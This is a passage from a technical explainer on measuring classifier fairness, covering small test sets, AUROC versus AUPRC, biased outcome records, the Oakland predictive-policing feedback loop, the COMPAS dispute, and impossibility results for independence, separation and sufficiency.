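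Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that treating every result as equally likely is unrealistic, because it gives a very poor classifier as much weight as a good one. They also note that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect fairness and undefined values occur. But the problem remains even if results aren't equally likely. With the true rates of 96 and 80 per cent from the worked example, a test set with one positive per group would show no gap 78 per cent of the time.

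Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of about 1,100 census records, varying the share of positives from 1 to 99 per cent. When positives were rare, the measured equal opportunity gap became unstable. At 1 per cent, a test set held only three or four positives. Gaps in positive predictive value were even less stable.

Changing the groups' relative sizes had much less effect on the equal opportunity gap, apart from producing more undefined values. This is because the list of possible results covers every conceivable classifier, and the differences among classifiers hide the sampling error of any one. Group size still matters when auditing a given classifier, because halving group B's share of a random sample increases the standard error of group B's true positive rate by about 40 per cent.

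Unequal group sizes can make a worse model look fairer. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) proposes a fairness score based on the size of prediction errors. The method ranks people from the smallest error to the largest and plots each group's cumulative share of the total error. The score is higher when the groups' curves are closer together.

They tested it on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 10 per cent of whom belonged to a minority. Group membership had no effect on the outcome. They then added random noise to the model's predictions for the minority only. The table shows the results for logistic regression.

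| | Original predictions | Noise added for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, majority | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Average error, minority | 0.052 | 0.110 |
| Fairness score (1 is best) | 0.586 | 0.718 |
| p-value of the permutation test | 0.70 | 0.0009 |

The minority's error doubled, yet the fairness score improved, as it did for the other three kinds of model. This is probably because the curves reflect each group's share of the total error. A 10 per cent minority normally contributes far less error than a 90 per cent majority, and the score counts this as a difference between the groups. The noise raised the minority's share from about 9 to 18 per cent, which brought it closer to the majority's.

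The permutation test avoids this mistake. It first subtracts the part of the difference between the curves that group sizes alone would produce. It then shuffles the group labels many times, keeping the sizes fixed, and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the real one. The test found no disparity in the original predictions but detected one in the noisy predictions for all four models.

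Atif and Giudici also applied the test to mortgage applications in New York State, and it rejected equality for every model. This result is harder to interpret because, by their figures, lenders had declined about 31 per cent of minority applications and 17 per cent of the others. When base rates differ, even the best possible score can have different error distributions in the two groups, as in the worked example. The test therefore shows that errors differ, but it doesn't show that a better model could remove the difference.

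### Two areas under curves

Researchers often compare groups without choosing a threshold, by plotting a classifier's performance at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it (AUROC), called the AUC in earlier sections, is the chance that a positive scores higher than a negative. The precision-recall curve plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (the true positive rate). Researchers usually approximate the area under this curve (AUPRC) with a sum called average precision.

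The AUPRC depends directly on the base rate, unlike the AUROC. A score that ranks people at random has an AUROC of 0.5 in any group, but its AUPRC is roughly the group's base rate. The next table gives both measures for the worked example and for the earlier counterexample, in which the two groups had equal error rates.

| | AUROC, group A | AUROC, group B | Average precision, group A | Average precision, group B |
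|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Counterexample | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

In the counterexample, the files separate positives from negatives equally well in both groups, so the whole difference in average precision comes from the base rates. Sutariya and Petersen therefore advise against comparing AUPRC between groups with different base rates. Researchers still make this comparison. For example, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of bias in chest X-ray diagnosis, uses the largest difference in AUPRC between groups as its measure of fairness.

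Groups with similar AUROCs can still have different error rates at a shared threshold. In the worked example, the AUROC is slightly higher for group B, although the classifier rejects qualified members of that group five times as often. Sutariya and Petersen found something similar in their X-ray data. Racial groups did not differ significantly in AUROC, but the shared threshold fell at different points on their similar ROC curves, so the model was significantly more likely to label abnormal X-rays as normal in some groups than in others.

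The choice of area also matters when developers use it to select a model. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain the difference with two formulas:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − share of negatives × average of (FPR ÷ share of cases with higher scores)

To calculate each average, we set the threshold at each positive's score in turn. Near the top of the ranking, few cases have higher scores, so the division makes a false positive there count for more.

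Suppose two of ten applicants would succeed, and they are ranked second and tenth. Moving the second-ranked applicant up one place raises the average precision from 0.35 to 0.60. Moving the tenth-ranked applicant up one place instead raises it only to 0.36. Either change raises the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50.

Members of a group with a low base rate tend to have low scores, so correcting mistakes about them does little to raise the AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the score is calibrated for one group and that group's base rate approaches zero, the single correction that would raise the AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only members of the other group.

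A simulation illustrated the effect with two groups whose base rates were 5 and 1 per cent. Each round generated 15 slightly shuffled versions of the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the group with the higher base rate and worsened it in the other. But each group had only 100 members, so the group with the lower base rate had about one positive in each simulated dataset.

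The effect was mild in four real datasets, where the base rates were closer together. Across eight comparisons by sex or race, AUPRC generally favoured the group with the higher base rate more strongly when the base rates were further apart. The theorem and experiments show that selecting by AUPRC carries a risk, but they do not show that it does substantial harm when base rates differ only moderately.

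McDermott and colleagues wrote partly in response to a widespread belief that the AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without citing a source. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives are especially costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A later guide, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), also criticises the AUPRC for mixing the quality of a ranking with the base rate. It adds that the rarity of positives is separate from the seriousness of mistakes, so rarity alone is no reason to change the measure.

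### What to report

A reader can judge a group's error rate only if the auditor gives the counts behind it. The organisers could report those counts for the test set of 1,000.

| Measure | Group A | 95% interval | Group B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 384 of 400 (96%) | 93.6–97.5% | 32 of 40 (80%) | 65.2–89.5% |
| False positive rate | 96 of 400 (24%) | 20.1–28.4% | 8 of 160 (5%) | 2.6–9.6% |

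These are Wilson intervals, which Sutariya and Petersen use for rates of this kind. They are more reliable than the simple formula when counts are small. If a classifier accepted all ten positives in a group, the simple formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the rate were certain to be 100 per cent. The Wilson interval would run from 72 to 100 per cent.

The choice of test should depend on the number of cases in the smallest cell. Ferrara and colleagues use a standard large-sample test only if every relevant cell has at least 30 cases. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the counts. The sample has 1,000 people, but the classifier rejected only 8 positives from group B and 16 from group A, so the organisers should use the Bayesian method.

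Significance tests should also allow for the number of comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value among ten tests to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The gap of 16 points has a p-value of about 0.012, so it would be significant as the only comparison but not if it had the smallest p-value of ten.

A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, suggest also reporting the probability that the gap exceeds a size worth acting on, the width of the gap's interval and the number of positives in the group. If the organisers cared about gaps above 5 points, that probability would be roughly 96 per cent. With only 40 positives from group B, they might still decide to collect more data before changing the classifier. Fan and Wang say the strength of evidence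 required depends on the drawbacks of acting and of waiting.

An auditor should say which sources of uncertainty an error rate's interval covers. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems, gives 216 bootstrap intervals, including some for a group of 42 people. It states that these intervals describe the methods as already fitted, not how the results might change after retraining. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained each model 250 times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and reported many p-values as zero. But any two of those training sets shared more than 99 per cent of their data, so the results show little about how a model trained on new data would treat the same groups.

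## When the recorded base rate is not the true one

So far, the course organisers have had correct records of who succeeded. In practice, a group can have three different base rates: the share of its members who really succeed, the share recorded as successes, and the share of successes in the sample used to train or test the classifier. Designers can make the sample differ from the records on purpose, for example by rebalancing it, and can then allow for the change. A difference between the records and what really happened is harder to notice, because the usual error rates are calculated as if the records were correct.

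### How records depart from the world

Designers often cannot observe the outcome they care about, so they predict a proxy for it. *Introduction* gives as examples arrests as a measure of crime and managers' reviews as a measure of a good employee. *Introduction* treats faults in the outcome as especially serious because they are certain to bias the predictions, while faults in other variables may not. Changing the proxy may only replace one bias with another. If an employer replaces reviews with sales figures, customers' prejudices can affect the data instead of managers'.

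Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, reports that arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their strategy. The highest proportion of these arrests was in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Arrests by the housing police rose from 0 to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57, so the pattern of arrests followed where officers were deployed. Police records can also miss crimes against minorities. Isaac cites research that found non-white victims were less likely to report crimes.

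Even when the outcome is suitable, the people who record it may make more mistakes about one group than about another. Positives can also be missing from the sample, for example if successful members of group B move away and don't answer a follow-up survey.

Another problem, selective labels, arises when decision-makers see outcomes only for the people they accept. Suppose the organisers had always admitted only applicants with strong files. Their records would cover 4,800 people from group A and 400 from group B. The recorded base rate would be 80 per cent in both groups, although the true rates are 50 and 20 per cent. The recorded true positive rate would be 100 per cent in both groups, because the records would leave out rejected applicants who would have succeeded.

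Finally, predictions can change the outcomes they predict. *Classification* points out that the standard theory assumes they do not. For example, a college that expects a student to drop out may offer help that keeps the student enrolled. A prediction can also make itself come true. If a property website publishes a low estimate for a house, buyers may lose interest and the price may fall.

### One success in five recorded as a failure

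Suppose the organisers recorded one in five of group B's successes as failures, whether the file was strong or weak, and made no other mistakes. The 400 recorded successes are then four fifths of the true total of 500, so group B's true base rate is 25 per cent. All 400 people with strong files and 100 of the 1,600 with weak files succeed.

The next table compares the records with this case and two others. In one, the organisers made the same number of mistakes but only about people with weak files. In the other, they made no mistakes, but a random half of group B's successes is missing from the records. The rates are for the rule that accepts strong files.

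| Group B | Records | Truth if mistakes ignore the file | Truth if all mistakes concern weak files | Truth if half the successes are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file, succeeds | 320 | 400 | 320 | 640 |
| Strong file, fails | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Weak file, succeeds | 80 | 100 | 180 | 160 |
| Weak file, fails | 1,520 | 1,500 | 1,420 | 1,520 |
| Base rate | 20% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
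| False positive rate | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 100% | 80% | 89% |

If the mistakes ignore the file, the recorded true positive rate is still right, because the recorded successes are a random sample of the real ones. The recorded false positive rate is wrong because the 1,600 recorded failures include 100 people who succeeded, and the rule accepted 80 of them. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, express this as a weighted average. For false positives, it gives

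recorded FPR = share of recorded failures that are real × true FPR + share that are really successes × true TPR

In the example, this is (1,500 ÷ 1,600) × 0 + (100 ÷ 1,600) × 0.8 = 0.05.

The mistakes also affect comparisons between the groups. According to the records, 80 per cent of those admitted from each group succeed, so the decisions appear to satisfy sufficiency, but in fact everyone admitted from group B succeeds.

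If the mistakes depend on the file, the recorded true positive rate can be wrong too. When all 100 mistakes concern people with weak files, the rule misses 180 of the 500 successes, so the actual true positive rate is 64 per cent. The gap between the groups is then 32 points, twice as large as in the records.

Recording failures as successes distorts the true positive rate instead. If the organisers had recorded one in twenty of group A's failures as successes, regardless of how strong their files were, the recorded false positive rate of 24 per cent would still be right. But the actual true positive rate would be 100 per cent, not the recorded 96, because nobody in group A with a weak file would have succeeded.

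In the first case, the mistakes change no decisions, because the recorded chance of success stays well above one half for strong files and well below it for weak ones. They would change decisions for files nearer the threshold. For example, a classifier trained on the records would reject members of group B with a recorded chance of success of 45 per cent, although their true chance would be 56 per cent.

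### Recovering the best rule with a fairness constraint

A fairness criterion can sometimes correct for biased records. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse this with unlimited data and a classifier that can use the group label. They assume that the best rules for the two groups accept the same share of people and are wrong with the same probability, η, whatever the decision. The groups therefore have equal true base rates. The records are correct for group A, but for group B they may have either or both of two faults:

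- **Missing positives:** each success stays in the data only with probability β.
- **Biased labels:** each success becomes a recorded failure with probability ν.

Suppose group B has 1,800 members, the best rule accepts 900 of them, and η is one third, so 600 of the 900 succeed and 300 fail. If only a third of the successes stay in the data, the records for these people contain 200 successes and 300 failures. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would therefore reject all 900, along with the rest of the group.

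If the designer requires equal true positive rates, a classifier that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A. If A is four times as large as B, the best rule accepts 3,600 of A's members, of whom 2,400 succeed and 1,200 fail. Rejecting everyone would avoid 100 recorded mistakes in group B but add 1,200 in group A, so the constrained classifier keeps the best rule.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever two inequalities hold. Here r is group B's share of the population, and β₊ and β₋ are the probabilities that a success and a failure from group B stay in the data:

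(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊) > 0

The first inequality ensures that the best rule makes fewer recorded mistakes than rejecting everyone would, and the second ensures that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both hold however severe the faults are, as long as some recorded successes remain.

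The next table shows which other methods can recover the best rule. Reweighting here means giving group B's recorded successes more weight until its base rate matches group A's.

| Method | Missing positives | Biased labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
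| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails when labels are biased because the best rule accepts people wrongly recorded as failures. Accepting them raises group B's recorded false positive rate, so the best rule appears to violate the criterion.

Reweighting can fail because errors in the records may cancel out in the base rate. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B succeed and the files predict success perfectly. The records wrongly count half of the successes as failures and omit two thirds of the real failures. That leaves 100 recorded successes among 400 people, so the recorded base rate matches the true rate of 25 per cent and reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people the best rule would accept are recorded as failures.

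Blum and Stangl also conclude that demographic parity cannot recover the best rule. This is correct when positive examples are missing, because their absence changes the share of recorded people whom the rule accepts. But biased labels alone do not change anyone's features, so the best rule still accepts equal shares of both groups. Sharma and Deshpande's more general conditions imply that demographic parity can recover the rule when only the labels are biased.

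The assumption of equal true base rates limits these results. Blum and Stangl defend it for some settings, such as alleged crimes that are about equally common across groups but lead to very different arrest rates. In the worked example, the true base rates still differ after the records are corrected, at 50 and 25 per cent. The best rule then has true positive rates of 96 and 80 per cent, so an equal opportunity constraint would exclude it. Sharma and Deshpande extend the recovery result to many other distributions, but their extension still requires the best classifier to satisfy the criterion on the true data.

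### How well the criteria withstand biased labels

A classifier that satisfies a fairness criterion on biased records may not satisfy it in reality. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, examined demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, and equalized odds. In their main model, a firm sets a threshold for each group on a continuous score, and the records label a random share of group B's qualified people as unqualified. They proved that demographic parity and equal true positive rates still hold on the true data, but equal false positive rates do not. Equalized odds includes equal false positive rates, and their experiments showed that it could also be badly violated.

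The results depend on the kind of error. If the records instead count some unqualified members of group A as qualified, demographic parity and equal false positive rates remain reliable, but equal true positive rates generally do not. If the features are wrong, such as test scores that are too low for group B, none of these three criteria is reliable in general.

A fairness criterion can still hold while the decisions get worse. In the main model, biased labels raise the thresholds for both groups, so the firm rejects more qualified people from each. Blum and Stangl's classifier avoids this because everyone in their model has a chance of success of either η or 1 − η. With no borderline cases, a moderate error in the estimates need not move anyone across the threshold.

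Liao and Naghizadeh also simulated biased labels in credit score data. Under a constraint meant to equalise false positive rates, the difference in those rates rose from below 1 percentage point to about 4 as the bias grew. Without any fairness constraint, even fairly low levels of bias would have led the lender to reject all Black applicants.

More recent experiments suggest that biased labels can do more damage than a group's small share of the training data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or relabeled some of its positives as negatives. They then measured the equal opportunity gap on unaltered test data. The table shows three of their eight comparisons, with gaps in percentage points. The second column shows how well the other features reveal group membership.

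| Task and groups | AUC for predicting the group | Unaltered data | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | Whole group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Disease in chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap as much as removing all the women. Changing labels had much less effect on the gap in the employment data, where the features are poor indicators of group membership. A model that can't tell the groups apart applies what it learns from the false labels to everyone, so the true positive rate falls in both groups.

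Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding people from a group with biased labels can be worse than leaving the group out. When a fifth of the positive labels were changed, the average gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons. But the difference exceeded its standard deviation in only one, so this evidence is weak. The researchers also treated the original labels as correct, although one dataset records new arrests, the same proxy that complicates the dispute over the COMPAS score.

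### A feedback loop in Oakland

Predictions can increase the bias in the records they are based on. Lum and Isaac (2016) demonstrated this in *To predict and serve?* with drug crimes in Oakland, California. They compared police records with estimates of drug use, which they made by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with the city's demographics. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, although estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

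They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software to police departments. It divides a city into squares and predicts each square's crime rate for the next day from past records alone. Isaac gives the formula for square n at time t as

predicted rate = μₙ + sum over past crimes in the square of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here μₙ is the square's usual level of recorded crime. After each crime, the second term adds a temporary increase whose size and duration depend on θ and ω. The police would send extra patrols to the squares with the highest predictions.

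Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to every day of 2011. It mostly selected areas that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups.

To simulate feedback, they assumed that officers would observe 20 per cent more crime in each targeted square and added these crimes to the records used for later predictions. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, predicted crime rates in targeted squares rose increasingly far above those in other squares. If we count a person with no recorded offence as a positive, this feedback lowers the recorded base rate in the targeted areas even if behaviour there does not change.

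The study was a simulation that assumed the 20 per cent figure. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol said that it did not predict drug crimes, although Isaac cites an email in which the company's lobbyist listed them among the crimes it could predict.

Other critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked on the study, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession. It added that the feedback loop does not depend on the estimates of drug use, since even representative records would become unrepresentative if officers found more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The group is right about the loop, but the claim that the original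 records were biased does depend on those estimates.

### What other evidence can reveal

*Classification* calls independence, separation and sufficiency observational criteria because we can check them using only the joint distribution of the features, group, score and outcome. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, eight numbers are enough to check them. We cannot tell from these numbers how a disparity arose. A difference in acceptance rates could come from a prejudiced decision-maker or from inequality elsewhere in society.

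In the worked example, group B's recorded base rate is compatible with all the cases in the earlier table, and no criterion calculated from the records can distinguish between them. Even if the records are correct, they don't show why group B has fewer strong files, and the right response depends on the reason. Its members may have gone to worse schools, the organisers may have marked their files unfairly, or its strongest candidates may have applied elsewhere.

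Rechecking a few outcomes could rule out some of these possibilities. The organisers could contact 20 of the 80 members of group B who had strong files but are recorded as failures. If the mistakes were unrelated to the strength of the file and affected one success in five, all 20 would turn out to have succeeded. If all the mistakes concerned weak files, none would. To deal with selective labels, the organisers could admit some applicants with weak files at random and see how they do. This would use up some places, but it would provide outcomes for applicants the usual rule rejects.

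An independent source can also help, as the health survey did in Oakland, provided its errors are less serious. Some people conceal their drug use in surveys, but Lum and Isaac argue that they have more reason to hide it from the police. For biased labels, Blum and Stangl point to randomised studies of how employers treat résumés. Such studies can separate the effect of group membership from differences between the applicants.

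Patterns in the training data may offer clues about which group's labels are more accurate, but only under further assumptions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a method that treats the group with the lower average loss early in training as the one with more accurate labels. It chose correctly in every test in which one group had cleaner labels. The same reasoning would fail in the worked example, because the recorded outcomes are easier to predict for group B than for group A (a mean squared error of 0.07 compared with 0.115), even though only group B's records contain mistakes.

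## Which fairness criteria can hold together when base rates differ

Even with correct records and unlimited data, a designer would have to choose between fairness criteria. When base rates differ, no two of independence, separation and sufficiency can hold together, with a few exceptions. Psychologists studying educational tests knew of similar conflicts fifty years ago. *Classification* credits Richard Darlington with stating four criteria in 1971 and arguing visually that they are incompatible except in degenerate cases. The subject became widely known in 2016, when journalists and a software company disagreed about the COMPAS risk score.

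### The dispute over COMPAS

The American news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County with their later arrests, and concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Here, a positive is a defendant who was arrested again within two years, so a false positive is a defendant who was labelled high-risk but not arrested again in that time. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts both medium and high scores as high-risk. The percentages differ slightly from those in the first section because ProPublica used a larger sample for these counts.

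| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups.

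Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same mistakes by different totals. The 805 Black defendants mistakenly labelled high risk made up 45 per cent of Black defendants with no new arrest and 37 per cent of Black defendants labelled high risk. The 349 white defendants mistakenly labelled high risk made up 23 per cent and 41 per cent of the corresponding white groups. The error rate is therefore higher for Black defendants by the first calculation and slightly higher for white defendants by the second.

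Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the threshold for a high-risk label too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that raising the threshold did not remove the imbalance in error rates. She also showed that, because base rates differed between groups, error rates had to be unequal whenever predictive values were equal.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the share of defendants who reoffended within two years from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates but lowers the positive predictive value. If the error rates stayed exactly the same, the predictive value for all defendants would fall from 61 to about 52 per cent.

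### Independence and sufficiency

The conflict between independence and sufficiency needs only one premise, that base rates differ. Let a be the share of a group that a classifier accepts, v₁ the chance of success among those it accepts, and v₀ the chance among those it rejects. Every success belongs to someone the classifier either accepted or rejected, so

base rate = a × v₁ + (1 − a) × v₀

Under independence, both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Under sufficiency, people who receive the same prediction have the same chance of success in either group. A group's base rate is the average of these chances, weighted by how often each prediction is made, so if both criteria held, the base rates would be equal. The same argument works for a score with many values.

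In the worked example, v₁ is 80 per cent and v₀ is 5 per cent in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the organisers must therefore accept 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. They could raise group B's acceptance rate to 60 per cent by accepting 800 of its weak files at random. Only 360 of the 1,200 people accepted from group B would then succeed, giving a positive predictive value of 30 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for group A.

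### Independence and separation

This conflict needs three premises: base rates differ, the outcome has only two values, and the classifier is useful, meaning that it accepts positives and negatives at different rates. The share of a group that it accepts is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the base rate. If separation holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

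difference in acceptance rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Independence requires the two groups to have equal acceptance rates. If they share the same TPR and FPR, this is possible only when their base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier predicts no better than a lottery. In the earlier counterexample, both groups had a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 20 per cent, and the best rule accepted 55 per cent of group A and 34 per cent of group B. The difference of 0.21 is the difference in base rates, 0.3, multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR, 0.7.

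Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this proof and illustrate it with a bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The next table shows four possible classifiers, with the figure for experienced workers first.

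| Classifier | Share accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 30% at random | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal acceptance and TPR | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |
| Equal acceptance and FPR | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

Only the random choice satisfies both criteria. This matters in the Netherlands, where the Institute for Human Rights recommends checking whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this check is equivalent to independence. A classifier can pass it even when error rates differ greatly between groups, and can fail it when they are equal. The researchers therefore recommend looking at the base rates before relying on the check, even if the true outcomes are hard to obtain.

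The same conflict limits attempts to remove group information from the data before training. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, features that carry no information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about the outcome. This follows from the proof above, because any score based on such features would satisfy both independence and separation.

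### Separation and sufficiency

Unequal base rates and an imperfect classifier are almost enough to make separation and sufficiency incompatible. The clearest proof uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By Bayes' rule, a decision multiplies a group's odds by a factor that depends only on the error rates:

odds of success after acceptance = odds before × TPR ÷ FPR

odds of success after rejection = odds before × (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR)

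If separation holds, each factor is the same in both groups. Groups that start with different odds must end with different odds, so their predictive values differ. Morgenstern and Roth interpret the factor as the strength of the evidence that a decision provides. If we begin with different beliefs about two groups and receive equally strong evidence about each, our beliefs should still differ afterwards. To reach the same conclusion about both, we would need stronger evidence about one of them.

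| | Odds before | TPR ÷ FPR | Odds after acceptance | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, group A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Worked example, group B | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Counterexample, group A | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Counterexample, group B | 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 53% |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 63% |
| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.65 | 2.23 | 1.45 | 59% |

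In the worked example, admission is four times as strong a sign of success for group B as for group A, which exactly offsets group B's lower starting odds of success. In the COMPAS rows, a new arrest counts as success and a high-risk label counts as acceptance. The label is weaker evidence of a new arrest for Black defendants, whose starting odds of a new arrest are higher.

The proof fails only when both factors are zero or infinite, which happens if the classifier is right about everyone or wrong about everyone. A classifier that accepts every negative and rejects every positive satisfies separation and sufficiency whatever the base rates, because its decisions still reveal each outcome exactly. Morgenstern and Roth omit this second exception, as does *Classification*, but it has no practical importance.

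Chouldechova expressed the conflict as an identity. Among the people a classifier accepts, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of true positives is TPR times the number of positives, and there are p ÷ (1 − p) positives for every negative. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives per negative:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

For group A in the worked example, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.05. These match the false positive rates we counted earlier.

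Two groups can match on two of the three measures and differ on the third. After the interviews described earlier, group B matched group A on TPR and PPV, but its FPR was a quarter of group A's, just as its odds of success were.

The identity also explains the gap ProPublica found. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, which is the product of three Black-to-white ratios: 1.63 for the odds of a new arrest, 0.85 for false positives per true positive, and 1.38 for the true positive rate. The 0.85 reflects a small difference in predictive values, which narrowed the gap. If the predictive values had been equal and the true positive rates unchanged, the false positive rate would have been about 2.2 times as high for Black defendants.

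Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates a direct consequence of equal predictive values and unequal base rates. These conditions imply that error rates differ, but they do not determine by how much. With equal predictive values, the identity fixes only the ratio of FPR to TPR in each group. The levels of the two rates depend on the threshold and on how the scores are distributed.

### Scores and base rate tracking

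A score gives a designer more freedom than a yes-or-no decision, but a similar conflict remains. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Positives have the same average score in every group (balance for the positive class).
- Negatives have the same average score in every group (balance for the negative class).

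The two balance conditions are a weaker form of separation, since they concern only averages. Let x be the average score of a group's negatives and y that of its positives. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals its base rate:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

Rearranging this gives

x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p)

If the balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups, but the right side still differs between them. The first equation can then hold for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. In the worked example, the averages x and y are 0.23 and 0.77 in group A and 0.0875 and 0.65 in group B, so the left side is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which are their odds of success.

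The proof holds for any method of producing scores. A human expert who estimates probabilities faces the same conflict as an algorithm, and using the group label does not remove it.

Calibration demands accuracy as well as equal treatment, so some philosophers have looked for a weaker condition that might avoid the conflict. In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for all groups. Every calibrated score satisfies this, because the difference is zero for each group.

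Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) illustrate base rate tracking with two groups of three people in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Two people in the first group are positive and everyone scores 5/6, while one person in the second is positive and everyone scores 1/2. The scores are not calibrated, but they track the base rates because they exceed them by 1/6 in both groups.

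They prove that the weaker condition still conflicts with the two balance conditions. For any score,

average score − base rate = x − p × (x + 1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, base rate tracking requires the difference in base rates multiplied by (x + 1 − y) to be zero. When base rates differ, that again leaves only x = 0 and y = 1. The theorem also covers decisions if we treat acceptance as a score of 1 and rejection as 0. It therefore rules out combining separation with a criterion Robert Thorndike considered in 1971, which requires the share accepted in each group to equal that group's base rate.

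Stewart and colleagues also say, without giving a proof, that the conflict remains if we divide the average score by the base rate instead of subtracting. A score of 0 for every negative and 0.5 for every positive is an exception, because it gives a ratio of 0.5 in any group and satisfies both balance conditions but is not perfect in their sense. The exception does not help in practice, because assigning such scores still requires separating positives from negatives without error.

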